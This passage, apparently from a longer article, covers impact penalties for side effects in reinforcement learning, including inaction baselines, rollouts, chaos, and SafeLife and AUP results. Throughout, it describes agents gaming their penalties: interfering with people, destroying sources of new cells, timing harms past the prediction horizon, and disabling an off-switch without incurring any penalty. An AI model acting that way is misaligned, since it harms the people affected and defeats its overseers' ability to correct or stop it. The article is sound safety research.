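| Guards the vase | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Breaks the vase before the person arrives | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the middle column, the idle agent incurs a penalty of 0.1 when the vase survives and 0.9 when the person breaks it. The agent can lower its expected penalty by interfering with the person, which the inaction baseline was supposed to prevent.

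The last column shows the remedy that Krakovna and colleagues suggest. A simulator generates its chance events from a starting number called the random seed, so a designer can reuse the seed to rerun an episode with an idle agent while the person makes the same movements. They add that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, and Krakovna told AXRP that the answer was not very satisfying.

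The idle agent also gets a penalty of zero if we compare two predictions that each average over chance outcomes, because the vase has a 90 percent chance of surviving in both.

### When any action changes the weather

In a chaotic environment, tiny differences grow until they affect everything. In the interview, Filan gave the example of a butterfly that flaps its wings and changes all of the weather a year later. That probably should not count as a side effect, but steering a hurricane into a city should.

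Lindner and colleagues explain that if ordinary actions such as moving lead to a completely different future, every action incurs a heavy penalty and the agent stands still. If the designer lowers β until the agent moves, the penalty no longer restrains it, because real damage looks much like the chaotic differences that come with any action. The problem is less serious if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have chaotic effects, since the agent can do most jobs without them. They also note that the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because an agent with a crude model does not predict that its footsteps will move a storm.

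Coarser features help up to a point. Filan has written two test cases about a system that has to cool a data centre. In the first, the system could cool the building normally or cause an ice age, and either choice changes the position of nearly every air molecule. A penalty on changes in molecule positions doesn't distinguish the two, but a penalty on changes in average regional temperatures does. In the second, normal cooling shifts some hurricanes over empty land, while the harmful plan aims the same number of hurricanes at industrial countries so that they stop emitting the gases that warm the data centre. A penalty based on the number of hurricanes wouldn't distinguish these plans.

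Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose a city has a 2 percent chance of being hit by a storm if the system does nothing. With normal cooling, the chance is still about 2 percent, even though the storms themselves will differ. With the harmful plan, it is close to 100 percent. This works only while the agent is uncertain about the weather. An agent that could forecast every storm exactly would have no uncertainty to average over, and normal cooling would again look like a choice about which places to hit. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that implemented the idea.

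In the interview, Krakovna concluded more broadly that a useful penalty probably has to include some information about what people care about, either in its description of the world or in the weights it gives to different options.

Discounting can leave substantial weight on a future too chaotic to predict. Suppose predictions are reliable for 100 steps and are noise after that, with V equally likely to be 0 or 1 at each step in each future. With γ at 0.99, the noisy steps still carry 37 percent of the weight. Noise alone then adds about 0.18 to the stricter penalty for every action, because that penalty compares the futures step by step and two random values differ half the time. A penalty based on the rollout value RV averages each future before comparing them, so most of the noise cancels and only about 0.015 remains. The same averaging let an agent ruin a pond without penalty, so a designer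 has to choose between missing some real changes and penalizing a lot of noise.

### A crash at the end of every rollout

Looking further ahead can weaken the penalty in the winding road example from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. In the version with 50 bends, ten steps apart, the car crashes at any bend if nobody steers. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, and γ is 0.99. V for steering is 1 while the car is intact, and V for the coffee is 1 while the car is intact and the coffee is in its cup.

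| When the penalty compares the two futures | Steering through all 50 bends | Spilling the coffee five steps before a bend |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 50 | 1 |
| After 9 no-ops | 50 | 0 |
| After 20 no-ops | 0 | 0 |
| At all steps, through RV | 4.8 | 0.05 |

Without any look-ahead, the spill counts in full because the crash is still a few steps off. After nine no-ops, the crash hides the spill, while steering still incurs a penalty at every bend. After twenty no-ops, every future ends in a wreck, so nothing the agent does inside the car changes the penalty, and neither does driving off the road on purpose. The all-steps comparison keeps both penalties above zero, but the penalty for careful driving is about a hundred times the penalty for the spill.

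Letting go of the wheel has a penalty of zero in every row. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, warn that an agent with a stepwise baseline may therefore rate letting go and causing an accident as the least disruptive action. Changing β multiplies every entry by the same factor, so it can't put steering and spilling in the right order.

### Plans that are safe only when finished

Lindner and colleagues illustrate a problem with inaction rollouts using a robot that jumps. The rollout assumes the robot takes only no-op actions after take-off, so every predicted future includes a bad landing, and the penalty counts a fall that the robot would have avoided by landing properly. A rollout short enough to end while the robot is in mid-air would show no harm.

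This strictness can be useful. In another of Filan's test cases, a system has built most of a nuclear power plant that will soon start running, but hasn't yet added the safety features. If the system stops now, the plant will release radiation. Filan uses the case to check that a penalty doesn't depend too much on the order of the work, and a penalty that uses stepwise rollouts fails this check. The step that makes the plant able to run incurs the penalty for a radiation leak, and adding the safety features afterwards doesn't cancel it. An agent that adds the safety features first never incurs that penalty. That order is also better for a machine that might break down halfway. Turner argued in 2018 that penalties of this kind make an agent safe to switch off, because the penalty for each action already covers a future in which the agent stops after that action.

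But a jump has no safe order, and neither does crossing the dog's path in Turner's gridworld. The agent there waited until late in its plan, when the prediction ended before the dog arrived. In the same way, if every prediction ends at step T and a harm takes d steps to appear, the agent can cause it without penalty in any of the last d steps. The planners in the 2019 study always predicted up to time step 9, so an action at step 1 was followed by eight predicted no-ops and an action at step 8 by one.

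Moving the end date along with the agent would close the gap, but small penalties would then no longer add up correctly. A designer can instead keep a common end date but set it well after the last step on which the agent may act. If the agent has to stop at step 100 and every prediction runs to step 300, the prediction for even its last action covers 200 steps. The first action then needs a rollout of almost 300 steps, with the errors and chaos that come with that length.

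### Evidence from SafeLife

SafeLife tests side effects in a much larger world than the gridworlds above. Wainwright and Eckersley built it on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward for creating patterns of living cells in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns have no effect on its reward, and many are fragile. A disturbed pattern may settle, die out or spread for many steps, so the damage often takes time to show.

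They measure side effects once, at the end of an episode:

1. They run the final board forward for another 1,000 steps without the agent.
2. They take a copy of the starting board, run it without the agent for as long as the episode lasted, and then run it for 1,000 further steps.
3. For each type of cell, they average its locations over each set of 1,000 states.
4. They compute the earth mover's distance between the two averages, which measures how far cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. Cells with no counterpart add a fixed amount.

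The averaging keeps a flickering pattern from counting as damage just because it is at a different point in its cycle. But when the board has random elements, chance alone still makes two runs without any agent differ by roughly 10 percent of the average number of random cells.

This score measures effects far into the future, but it requires an exact simulator. Wainwright and Eckersley used it only for testing, because an agent trained on it would just learn to pass the test. For training, they used a simple penalty on cells that differ from the starting state. On boards with random sources of new cells, this penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the sources to keep the board unchanged.

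One group of levels tests foresight directly. To reach the exit, the agent has to cross either a green oscillating pattern, which does not recover, or a yellow chaotic one, which soon grows back. The immediate damage is similar, and the difference appears only in later steps. In these levels, even a mild starting-state penalty almost completely stopped agents from finding the exit, and it made them no safer.

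In 2020, Turner and colleagues ran AUP without rollouts on four other SafeLife tasks, using one auxiliary goal that a neural network had derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Create patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns near random sources of new cells | 111% | 39% |
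| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

A one-step penalty prevented a good deal of damage in a world where damage spreads over time. This is probably because disturbing a pattern the agent can't restore lowers attainable utility at once, just as dropping a vase from a high-rise does before it lands, so no forecast is necessary.

Attainable utility still had a short horizon. Its discount factor, γ = 0.97, halves the weight on future rewards every 23 steps, while an average episode on the task with more green cells lasted about 780 steps by the end of training. Wainwright and Eckersley had chosen 0.97 as SafeLife's default because it helped agents learn their task. Larger values made exploration hard because an agent's expected gains and later losses tended to cancel, while smaller values led agents to guard what they had already built and get stuck.

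The results don't show that rollouts are unnecessary, because Turner and colleagues did not test a version with them. A score taken at the end also can't distinguish immediate damage from damage that spread later, and three of the four tasks are static until the agent touches something. Turner and colleagues left the levels with the green and yellow crossings for future work, although those are the ones designed to separate short-term from long-term effects. They also warn that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values do not reflect.

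The figures vary a good deal between experiments. When Turner and colleagues tried a range of settings on the easy task, the default settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28 percent in the main experiment. They report that performance seemed sensitive to which levels the generator produced. In the main comparison, they tested agents on the same levels used for training.

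All of these results come from small networks trained in 2019 and 2020. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used the SafeLife suite, because most earlier work on side effects used gridworlds simple enough to solve with a table of values. Turner's 2022 dissertation reprints the AUP results. More recent tests of delayed effects, such as Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesaler, use language models without an impact penalty, so they don't update the SafeLife figures.

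### Better defaults than doing nothing

Several of these problems come from the no-op itself, and researchers disagree about what should replace it, partly because they disagree about what a baseline is for. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) treat the baseline as what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent did not cause it. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. The first view works well when the comparison is with a car that never left its parking space. But an agent that is already driving is responsible for the crash if it lets go of the wheel, which favours the second view.

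The simplest replacement is a safe default written by hand, such as following the road. The spilled coffee then counts for as long as it stays spilled, and ordinary steering adds no penalty because the default steers too. Lindner and colleagues say experts could write such policies, but that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that has to be solved before anyone uses impact penalties there.

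Another proposal is to let the agent's branch of the rollout follow the agent's current policy, while the baseline branch still does nothing. The robot could then jump and land. The soup-heating robot would no longer incur 0.55 for lighting the burner, because the prediction would include switching it off. It would still incur 0.61 for switching the burner off if the penalty counts gains as well as losses, because the kitchen still burns down in the baseline branch. This penalty also counts the same change repeatedly. Suppose a plan makes a change of size 1 in ten equal steps. The first prediction includes the whole change, the second includes the remaining nine tenths, and so on, so the penalties add up to 5.5.

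Using the agent's policy in both branches stops the repetition but brings back an earlier problem. If an agent would disable its off-switch at step 2 whenever it had not done so at step 1, it stays on in both futures, so disabling the switch at step 1 incurs no penalty. Either version also needs a model of everything the policy might do, and the penalty changes as training changes the policy.

The table sets these proposals beside the remedies from earlier sections.

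| Remedy | Delayed harm it catches | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | Harm that the agent can no longer prevent once it has acted | Learned values, but no model |
| Rollouts compared at one future step | Harm present at that step | A model of inaction up to that step |
| Rollouts compared at all steps | Harm at any delay, with less weight the later it comes | A model of inaction that stays accurate for hundreds of steps, and a world where inaction is safe |
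| Rollouts with a hand-written default | The same, including harm that a crash would have hidden | A safe default policy for each kind of task |
| Rollouts with the agent's own policy in its branch | Harm that the agent will not go on to prevent | A model of everything the policy might do |
| Initial inaction baseline | Harm that has appeared by the last comparison and that the agent has not repaired | A model of the idle world for as long as the agent runs, and a task reward that protects the task's results |
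| Comparing whole plans | Harm that the finished plan has caused by the chosen date | A model of everything the agent might do |
| Comparing probabilities | Harm that the agent's actions make more likely, without counting chaotic differences | Probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions |
| A judge with foresight | Whatever the judge foresees | A judge who understands the environment |
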